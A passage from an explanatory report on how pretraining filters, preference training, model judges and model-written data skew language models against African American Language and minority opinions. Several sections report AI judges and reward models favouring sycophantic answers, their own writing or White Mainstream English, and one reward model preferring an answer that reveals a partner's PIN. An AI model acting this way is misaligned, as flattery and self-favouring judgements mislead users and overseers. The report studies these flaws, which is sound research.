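| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The speakers recognised the dialect least often where the model was most confident. A list of rappers or search terms can be full of words and names that hint at a tweeter's neighbourhood but contain no African American Language (AAL) grammar.

Weighted by the number of documents in each band, about 42% of these texts contained recognisable AAL. The bands include only about 60,000 of the 280,604 C4 documents counted as AAL. The rest apparently received the label with a probability below 0.5, because the other three options were even less likely, and the published percentages do not cover them.

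The 37% removal rate is therefore hard to interpret. If 42% of the labelled documents were genuine AAL, the word list could have removed anywhere from none to nearly 90% of the genuine ones and still have removed 37% overall. A second program, which looks for grammatical features such as the dropped "is" in "he good", gives some evidence of a real effect. Among the texts labelled as AAL, every feature it checked was less frequent after the word list was applied. But long documents are more likely to contain both a given feature and a banned word, so length may explain part of the drop.

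This doubt applies less to the studies of toxicity labels by Sap and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues, who used the dialect model on tweets, the kind of text it was built for.

### What the test of sixteen filters can show

The finding that 13 of 16 filters favoured White Mainstream English also depends on the dialect model. Deas and colleagues compared the average scores of web texts that the model labelled as AAL or as white-aligned English with a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, native speakers had found AAL in fewer than a third of the texts that the model gave such a high probability of being AAL. If the texts in this test were similar, many of the low scores went to lists of names and search terms, which a good filter should remove. The texts labelled AAL were also shorter, averaging 510 words or tokens against 785, and Gururangan and colleagues had found that at least one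 quality filter favours longer texts.

The number of documents a developer would lose also depends on the cut-off. A filter could give AAL lower scores on average and still keep most of it if the cut-off is lenient.

Most filters preferred transcripts of AAL conversations to tweets and song lyrics, and those transcripts did not depend on the dialect model. But the researchers had no matching transcripts of White Mainstream English speakers, so that test cannot show whether the filters treat the two dialects equally. Scoring interviews on the same subjects in both dialects would be a better test.

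Even an accurate count of AAL documents would not show whether a model could learn the dialect well from them. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those seemed machine-generated, and others were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents labelled AAL shared passages with hip hop lyrics, which are a real use of AAL but a poor guide to how someone would ask a chatbot a question.

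The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the C4 texts they assessed reinforced stereotypes. That figure deserves little weight because their agreement on this question was no better than chance. Their judgements about who had written a text were much more consistent.

### When a language model grades the web

FineWeb-Edu's developers used written instructions, rather than a collection of examples, to define good text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that they asked Meta's Llama 3 to rate the educational quality of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, then used the ratings to train a much smaller classifier that could affordably score the whole corpus. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cut-off of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%, while a cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, or 36%.

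This method makes the criterion explicit, which is an improvement over selecting text that resembles pages popular on Reddit. It also excludes most ordinary conversation by design, because everyday chat is rarely educational in any dialect. The tiny share of AAL in FineWeb-Edu could therefore come from the classifier's preference for textbook-like material, from lower scores for the dialect itself, or from the removal of junk that the dialect model had mislabelled as AAL.

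*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) helps separate the effect of style on classifier scores from the effect of content. In its experiment, a language model rewrote 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus then scored both versions. All three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages passed a cut-off of 3 when their originals had scored 2 or less.

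Some of the increase may be justified, since rewriting can make a muddled page clearer, and the language model may have added or dropped information despite its instructions. But scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested, so style probably has some effect of its own. Rewriting "He good, and he cheap" as "He is skilled and affordable" is the same kind of change. The researchers did not test dialects, but they could do so by comparing AAL pages rewritten in White Mainstream English with a control group reworded within AAL.

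The researchers also had three master's students rate each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a later version of Llama 3. The gap is probably smaller on typical pages, because the researchers selected pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting. Still, it suggests that the small classifier learned some of its errors from the larger model's ratings.

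### What the benchmark gains measure

Developers use these filters because they raise scores on the tests developers care about. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu outscored models trained on other open web corpora on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and on two sets of science questions. They matched the MMLU score of models trained on another corpus, Matrix, with about a tenth of the training text. A small developer may be unable to train a useful model without a reduction like that.

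Quality filtering has also improved models in Arabic and German. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a filter built by applying the FineWeb-Edu instructions to Arabic pages. The filter kept less text than a simpler classifier, but the model trained on its selection was more accurate across ten benchmark tasks. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models learned more from several passes over a small, strictly filtered corpus than from one pass over a larger, less filtered one.

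Nait Saada and colleagues, most of them at Apple, investigated where such gains come from. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from a web corpus, trying several sets of reference texts. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. But beyond a certain strictness, the models usually became worse at predicting the reference texts, when they should have become better if the filter had improved accuracy by finding pages like those texts. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters made models predict the reference texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

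This happens because the score compares how common a document is in the reference texts with how common it is in the crawl. A page can therefore score well by being very unlike the crawl, even if it is not typical of the reference texts. The researchers divided one reference set into ten bands by score. Stricter filtering helped the models predict the top band but made them much worse at predicting the bottom band. The top bands were also the closest in content to ARC-Easy. The benchmark improvement was therefore real, but stricter filtering also narrowed the range of text the models could predict well.

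They also tested whether the score measures quality more generally. When they damaged text by shuffling its words, models trained on cleaner text often predicted it better than models trained on equally damaged text. They argue that genuinely better training text should help in this way even when the model is predicting worse text. The classifier's selections did not show the same pattern. They conclude that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject than of quality.

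A developer therefore cannot assume that high-scoring text will teach a model to handle the dialect writing that the filter removed. The usual benchmarks would not reveal a failure, because they are unlikely to contain AAL, as Deas and colleagues point out. The Apple study did not test dialects either, so no one has yet measured how much a strict quality filter harms a model's handling of AAL.

The researchers recommend using classifiers to remove bad text on a large scale rather than to select a small "golden" part of the web. An earlier paper, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), tested several strengths of a filter like GPT-3's, and Gururangan and colleagues cite it as evidence that aggressive filtering makes models worse at later tasks.

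Large developers may eventually need less filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl with models trained on five filtered versions of it. Small models did worst when trained on the unfiltered text. But with enough passes over that text, models with at least 330 million parameters did better than those trained on any filtered version. This held even though the test text, from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic corpus, was much tidier than the crawl.

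Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter might become the best choice only at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about three million times as many as GPT-3's training took. This estimate is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, but it suggests that filters mainly save computing power, and that much of the text they remove would be useful to a model trained with enough computing power.

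### Filters in current open corpora

Developers often reuse one another's filters, so a bias in one classifier can affect many models. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, lists among the model's English sources FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, which were filtered with the same educational classifier. The Apertus developers also skipped their toxicity filter for these two corpora because they considered both sufficiently filtered already.

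The quality classifier for DCLM-Baseline was trained on different examples of good text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes trying several sets of examples, including question-and-answer posts paired with their top-voted answers. As Nait Saada and colleagues note, the final set combined answers from a Reddit forum with OpenHermes, a collection of synthetic text. Reddit users' votes therefore still influence which pages are kept, as they did for GPT-3, but model-generated text now does too.

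*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests classifiers on FineWeb2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb. As a check, the researchers read the 25 highest- and 25 lowest-scoring samples and found the top ones informative and the bottom ones poorly written or uninformative. This can catch an obviously broken classifier, but 50 extreme examples are too few to show what happens to a dialect that makes up less than 1% of a corpus.

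Public audits of these filters cover only part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested style and subject, while Stranisci and colleagues tested word lists and toxicity classifiers but no quality classifiers. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used clues in web addresses to label the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 by region. They could assign a region to only a quarter of the documents. When a page declared its own region, their most confident labels matched it only 41% of the time. The labels cover only pages that remained in the two corpora, so finding out which regions a quality classifier disfavours would also require labelling the pages it removed.

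## Raters' preferences that become a model's defaults (from 2022)

Filtering limits what a base model can learn to write, and post-training then determines which of its possible answers it normally gives. In 2022, OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT partly by having people rank its answers, and other developers adopted the method. While toxicity labeling can lead to a dialect being rejected outright, preference training can remove a way of writing from a model's answers even if no rater objects to it, because slightly more raters prefer something else.

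### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% habit

Suppose a user pastes the car-repair thread into a chatbot and asks who fixes transmissions. The model drafts two answers. Answer A is "The poster's cousin repairs them on weekends. He is good and inexpensive." Answer B is "The cousin be fixing them on the weekend. He good, and he cheap." Both answers are correct, and 60% of raters choose A.

Developers usually turn such choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that a rater prefers A with probability

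1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A 60% preference for one answer implies a reward gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Raters cannot compare every answer a model might write, so developers use the reward model to estimate the reward, r, for new ones.

They then train the chatbot, or "policy", to earn high rewards without drifting too far from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage. Training maximises

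average reward − β × distance from the reference policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π ÷ π_ref) over the policy's own answers, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new and old models give an answer. The number β sets the cost of drifting. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref × exp(r/β)

For two answers, this means

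new odds of A = old odds of A × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

If the old model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the new odds of A over B are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The new model gives A 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters preferred B. Answer A always earns slightly more reward, so without the distance penalty, training would push the model toward giving A every time.

The table shows how often the trained model would give A, starting from indifference.

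| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. Developers can't simply choose that value, because the model would also keep giving bad answers. If 75% of raters rejected an answer as dangerous, the model would still give it 25% of the time.

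An answer that was already rare drops in frequency by an even larger factor. If the old model gave B one time in 20, perhaps because filters had removed most African American Language (AAL) from its training text, the new model would give it about once in 1,100 with β = 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to a minority opinion on gun control.

The formula describes the end point of perfect training. Real training stops earlier, and a reward model estimates preferences from many different pairs instead of polling raters on each one. The Bradley–Terry model also cannot distinguish a panel in which six raters in ten always choose A from one in which every rater chooses A 60% of the time, although only the first panel contains a group that loses the answer it wanted.

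### A test with simulated raters

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model, but it makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption and aims for the same optimum. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested how it responds to preferences from raters who favour some demographic groups. They knew of no public dataset that identified its raters and also had answers marked for gender or race, so they made one by signing existing answers with first names that suggest a gender and a race, then simulating 60 raters with known biases.

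The simulated raters tended to favour women's names and names associated with Black people, but 20 of the 60 leaned the other way on race. When two answers differed only in the name, the one with the Black-associated name won about 67% of the votes. Training raised a small model's use of Black-associated names from 52% to 99% and its use of women's names from 50% to 96%. The votes of those 20 raters made almost no difference to how often the model used Black-associated names.

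The experiment shows that ordinary training can turn a moderate majority preference into a response the model gives almost every time. It cannot show how common such biases are among real people, because the raters were simulated and voted according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

Ferrara and colleagues then added a bias term, θ, for each rater. It raises or lowers the reward the rater appears to give any answer with the marked attribute, so training can treat part of a vote as bias instead of a judgement of quality. This removed 81% to 95% of the shift DPO had caused. They also tested it on the judgements of 227 real raters, who tended to prefer longer answers. DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and the correction removed about half of that increase.

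A developer cannot tell from the votes alone whether an attribute deserves a reward or all the raters share a bias towards it, because the votes would be the same either way, so the developer has to decide. Correcting for dialect would also require a program that reliably recognises dialect in a chatbot's answers, and the dialect model that researchers have used most often makes many mistakes outside tweets.

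### Who the raters were

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, has a section titled "Who are we aligning to?" OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which produced up to 36 pairs per prompt for training the reward model.

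OpenAI chose the contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. Such a test excludes careful workers whose views differ from the researchers' as well as careless ones. The company said it could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify.

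The contractors who rated the responses agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI saved money by collecting only one label for most comparisons, so there was usually no way to tell whether other raters would have disagreed. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, many of them admitted from a waiting list that had started with the company's own employees. At least 96% of the prompts were in English.

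This is unusually full disclosure. OpenAI had also surveyed the raters for an earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and found that they were more likely to be white and American. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) looked for similar details in the public documents for six series of models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The early reports that gave details described small groups of mostly young, highly educated raters. Reports on recent models, up to September 2025, gave no information about who the raters were. Those for GPT-5 and Claude 4 did not mention whether or how the developers used human ratings.

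### Whose survey answers models match

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls and recorded the probability that each model gave to each option. They then scored its match with a group as

1 − D ÷ (N − 1)

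where N is the number of options and D is the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. For example, suppose a group splits evenly between the first two of four options and a model always picks the first. Half the answers must move one step, so D is 0.5 and the score is 0.83. A high score can therefore hide the loss of half a group's opinions.

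The table compares an OpenAI base model with one that had gone through post-training.

| Group | Base model (davinci) | After post-training (text-davinci-003) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

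The post-trained model matched all of these groups less well than the base model did, but its match with liberal and wealthier people fell least, so it ended up closest to them. Santurkar and colleagues found that it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, such as approval of Joe Biden, while real groups were divided. Its answers resembled a caricature of liberal and moderate opinion, in which everyone gives the most common answer.

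The preference formula predicts this kind of concentration when β is small, but the comparison can't prove that ratings caused it, because OpenAI did not publish the two models' training details. AI21's post-trained model stayed close to its base models, so the shift is not inevitable. The raters' backgrounds are only a partial explanation. InstructGPT had almost no raters aged 65 or over, and OpenAI's later models matched that age group poorly, but so did the base models, which were trained without raters.

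These models are old, and the letter a model picks in a survey may differ from what it writes in conversation. But newer models still concentrate on one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of attempts when all the options should have been equally common, and traces the problem to post-training.

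### Dialects and countries before and after post-training

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared versions of the same models saved at different stages, which helps show when a skew arose. The models had to name the secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

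The base models did this poorly in every variety, getting about 5% to 8% correct. Training on example answers helped all three groups of speakers, but unequally. In one model built on Mistral, it raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. By the end of post-training, the gap between varieties had grown from about one point to as much as 17. Preference training changed little, although in one model it significantly improved accuracy for American English again. Most of this dialect gap therefore came from the example answers, not the ratings.

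The gap grew even though the post-trained models also worked better than the base models for Indian and Nigerian speakers. Transcripts in which Americans play the game may also be easier for reasons other than dialect, such as more familiar cultural references. The base models scored equally poorly for all groups, so their scores could not have shown such a difference.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models with answers to 245 survey questions from people in seven countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more closely Meta's Llama 2 agreed with Americans than with people elsewhere.

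| Compared with | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model had agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and post-training reversed this. The other models changed similarly. Their agreement with Americans relative to Germans and Australians did not change significantly. Meta has not released the version of Llama 2 produced between the two stages of post-training, so the researchers could not determine whether example answers or ratings caused its shift.

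A reward model's biases do not always carry over to the chatbot trained with it. The researchers gave Starling's reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' ratings of countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the chatbot trained with this reward model ranked countries much as its base model had, probably because few of the training prompts asked for opinions about countries. GPT-4, not human raters, had supplied the preferences used to train Starling, so the reward model's bias toward American views had come through another model.

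### How reward models score African American Language

Because reward models give low scores to machine-translated African American Language (AAL), they might rank the worse answer higher when a conversation is in AAL, or give higher scores to replies in White Mainstream English. Mire and colleagues tested both possibilities by translating 1,843 prompts, with their good and bad answers, into AAL.

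All 17 reward models chose the better answer less often after translation. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal to "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that revealed the PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

To test whether reward models encourage a chatbot to match the user's dialect, the researchers paired prompts in each dialect with answers in each. Every reward model scored White Mainstream English answers higher, whichever dialect the prompt was in. The preference was about as strong for AAL prompts as for the others, so the scores seem to have depended mainly on the answer's dialect and hardly at all on whether it matched the user's.

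The translations may exaggerate the problem. A program made them with fixed grammar and spelling rules, and AAL-speaking students had rated texts altered by its spelling rules as only moderately natural (3.0 out of 5), so some of the low scores could be due to odd sentences. On texts that people had written in both dialects, six of the reward models scored White Mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no clear difference. But those texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score. Human-written answers to real prompts in both dialects would be a better test than either.

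### Small preferences in the ratings

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined how flaws in preference data pass into reward models. They studied five chatbot habits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one habit at a time and keeping the rest as similar as possible. Four reward models trained on the same public preference data then scored both versions. Three large chatbots and a group of people also judged which version was better.

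In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the tests with rewritten answers, the reward models scored the answer with a list higher 89.5% of the time. Across all five habits, the models' choices differed from those of the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time.

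The 65.5% and 89.5% figures measure different things, so the jump between them is not evidence of a large amplification. The test counts which answer scores higher and ignores by how much. A reward model that had learned only a tiny bonus for lists would score the list higher almost every time if the answers were otherwise equal. People also liked most of the rewritten lists, so reward models and people agreed more on lists than on any other habit. Jargon is a clearer case of a learned flaw. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.18, but with β = 0.1, a model that started out indifferent would learn to use jargon 85% of the time.

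Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the reward models extra training on pairs in which the exaggerated version was the worse answer. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people preferred the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The same training could in principle use pairs that differ only in dialect, but the researchers did not try this.

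### A taste for typical text

Raters may favour some answers simply because they sound familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this with 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model considered its wording more probable. The researchers describe the reward as

r = true usefulness + α ln π_ref

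where α measures the taste for typical text. Their estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives a probability proportional to

π_ref^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness ÷ β)

Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, which favours answers that were already common. If three equally useful answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% before training, an exponent of 3 changes them to 78%, 17% and 5%. If a corpus contains little AAL, the base model will give an answer in that dialect a low probability, and this effect would lower it further, though *Verbalized Sampling* did not test dialects.

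The estimates of α do not prove that raters were irrational, because text that a base model finds probable is often clearer, and clarity makes a correct answer more helpful. The study measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the study's values of α cannot go directly into the formula's exponent. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which analysed raters' written reasons in a related dataset, found that only 5.9% mentioned style, though people may not notice that familiar wording has influenced them.

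Ratings are not the only reason chatbots repeat themselves. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which training on example answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also cites a study that traced an open model's tendency to write stories about a lighthouse and someone called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can make answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

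Less common answers often remain available after training. *Verbalized Sampling* found that asking models for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Users who don't know to ask this way still get the default.

### Written rules and model judges

Developers now replace many human ratings with models that follow written guidelines. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, developers write a list of principles and prompt a model to produce answers that follow it. Training then favours these answers over ones the model produced without the principles. In other versions, a model compares two answers and chooses one, as GPT-4 did for three of the four chatbots Ryan and colleagues studied. Chalkidis reports that models now write most of the post-training data for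 some model series, including Llama and Qwen.

Outsiders can read and criticise written rules if the developer publishes them, but the rules still reflect the views of whoever wrote them. Chalkidis found that all six series aimed for helpful, harmless and truthful answers, that the developers had apparently set these aims themselves, and that they rarely explained what to do when the aims conflicted. Anthropic was an exception in that its principles drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged attention to non-Western perspectives.

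The judge must also interpret the rules, using what it learned from its own corpus and raters. For example, developers list grammatical correctness under helpfulness. "He good, and he cheap" is grammatical in AAL, but a judge that treats White Mainstream English as the only standard would mark it down while applying the rule as written.

Model judges can favour a language even when the rules do not mention one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gave model judges pairs in which the correct answer was in Chinese and the wrong one in English. One judge was more likely to choose the wrong answer in these pairs than when both answers were in English, even when the gap in how predictable it found the two texts was the same. Familiarity with English wording therefore did not fully explain the preference. Model judges may also favour sycophantic answers more than people do. In tests by Bharadwaj and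 colleagues, they preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

Using several judges does not necessarily cancel out such errors. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) had several models label YouTube replies. The models agreed with people on an easy fifth of the replies, but on the rest they agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Averaging does not remove errors that models share, just as a larger corpus does not remove widely shared stereotypes.

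### Do judges prefer their own style?

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own answers when it acts as a judge. This tendency would help to reproduce a developer's existing style. It is hard to measure, since a good model may rank its own answers highly simply because they are better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. The judges did not know who had written the answers, and showing them the names reduced the bias by only about 8%. Removing the scoring guidelines did not weaken the bias.

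Models may favour their own text because it is usually predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own answers with other models' answers that were equally predictable to the judges. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, the result was 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for health questions. Predictability could therefore explain nearly all of the bias on the health questions, but not on the programming ones.

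*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for the quality of the work and the strictness of each judge. The judges rated models' selections, which contained no distinctive writing to recognise, so the result does not rule out a preference for a model's own style. Labels did affect the scores, with judges giving their own selections an average of 5.16 when the label correctly named them as the source and 4.60 when it named another model.

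On balance, this evidence suggests that judges have a real bias towards familiar or similar writing, though its size is uncertain. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges also favoured other models from the same family and models that behaved like them. Choosing a judge from a different company may therefore not be enough to avoid the bias if both companies trained their models on similar text.

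### Ratings from more people

The most obvious remedy is to ask a wider range of people. PRISM and Community Alignment contain preferences from people in several countries, and Anthropic has experimented with public input on a model's rules. In documents up to September 2025, Chalkidis found no sign that the developers of any of the six model series had adopted such a participatory scheme.

Making the panel of raters more representative would correct sampling errors, but it would not protect a minority whose preferences differ from the majority's. If 70% of AAL speakers and 38% of everyone else preferred answer B in the transmission example, a panel without any AAL speakers would give B 38% of its votes. A panel with 9% AAL speakers, roughly their share of the US population, would give it 41%. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, training on the first panel's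 votes would produce a chatbot that gives B 0.7% of the time. Training on the second panel's votes would raise this to 2.4%.

Raters can also choose only between the answers they are shown. If a model drafts both answers in White Mainstream English, raters cannot choose one in African American Language (AAL), however carefully the developer recruits them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests giving more weight to raters from a minority group when an answer particularly affects that group. It also proposes models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, so that one answer need not serve everyone. Telling a model whom to represent has had limited success. When Santurkar and colleagues prompted their models to answer as members of 22 groups, most models matched those groups somewhat better but still represented some much better than others.

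## Model-written text in later training data (from 2023)

People paste chatbot answers into blogs and product pages, and developers use models to generate trillions of tokens of training text. A bias introduced by filtering or human raters can therefore end up in the next model's training corpus. Since 2023, researchers have debated the effects of repeatedly training on model-written text. Much of the disagreement concerns whether developers keep the older human-written text.

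### Crawled pages, rewritten pages and copied answers

Model-written text enters later training data in three ways. A crawler may collect pages that people wrote with a chatbot, and the developer usually doesn't know which pages those are. A developer may also have a model write or rewrite documents for pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns to predict text. Or the developer may train the new model on a stronger model's answers to questions.

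Developers now use models to rewrite training text on a very large scale. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open model, describes using Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to rephrase Common Crawl pages with five different prompts. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens from 110 snapshots of the web, the oldest from 2013. Nvidia's developers also had the model translate pages from other languages into English and kept the translations that their quality classifiers scored well. After training had begun, they noticed that some high-scoring pages were ones they considered uninformative, such as advertisements and daily conversations. Daily conversations may teach a model little science, but they are one of the few sources from which it could learn how people talk.

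Other developers have published proportions for their training data. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens while preparing a 20-trillion-token mix, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text. *K2-V2* (2025) lists about 950 billion words of questions and answers written by a small Mistral model, alongside 3.5 trillion words of English web text. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and synthetic web pages together make up about 49% of the first phase of pretraining and 38% of the second. Ettinger and colleagues relied more on ordinary web pages. Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the main Olmo 3 mix, though chatbots may have written some of those pages too.

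One company's rewritten text can reach many models. Nvidia's Nemotron collection, which includes human and synthetic text, supplies about 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens described in *Motif 3* (2026). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) names a recent Nemotron corpus as the main source of its updated English web text. If Qwen3 tends to standardize dialect when it rephrases pages for Nemotron, models from several unrelated developers will learn from the standardized text. Outsiders can trace such reuse only when developers list their sources, as Droste, Fitzek and colleagues do for every dataset in their corpus in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

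Developers used to train on answers copied from other models mainly in post-training, but they now do so in pretraining as well. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a pretraining set for which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote questions with worked solutions in mathematics, code and general knowledge. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Qwen3 models summarised 5.4 million court cases and wrote out the reasoning for multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, so Nemotron learns some of its moral reasoning from another company's model. The benefits can be large. In a test on a smaller model, Nvidia's legal datasets raised average accuracy on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7.

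Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out when synthetic text helps. With large amounts of training text, a mixture of one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone were no faster, and textbook-style documents written by a model were notably worse. The ordinary pages came from an unfiltered crawl, so a good filter might have produced part of the same speedup.

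In one prompt, the researchers asked for clear, well-structured English like that of Wikipedia. A model following that instruction would probably remove the dialect from the cousin post, but they did not measure how rephrasing affected dialects.

### How much of the web is model-written

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI-generated), and the researchers counted scores of 0.2 or more as signs of AI authorship. They found such signs on 10% of the July 2026 pages. Many pages in that snapshot were published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and among those published since then, the figure was 35%.

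The 35% is less certain than the 10%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the 35% rests on at most 1,500 pages, and sites that date their pages may use AI more or less than other sites. The 10% also conflicts with the share of about a third that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* implies for August 2026. The one-month difference between the estimates cannot explain that gap, so the two studies must differ in their samples, their detectors or their thresholds for counting a page as AI-generated.

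In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) instead sampled pages that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They took at most one page per site and ran each page's longest paragraph through a commercial Pangram detector. By mid-2025, about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. This is a share of sites rather than of text, so a new hobby blog counts as much as a newspaper. It also describes the newest sites in a given month, while the Pew figure covers nearly four years of pages, so the two percentages match partly by coincidence. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a much higher figure, up to 74% of newly indexed pages, but calls it a projection.

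Dolezal and colleagues also found that in months with more AI text on the web, pages were closer to one another in meaning and more often positive in tone. Pages the detector flagged had an average similarity in meaning of 0.070, against 0.053 for the others, and an average positivity score of 0.70, against 0.34. The study found no significant increase in factual errors or in the similarity of writing styles as AI text spread.

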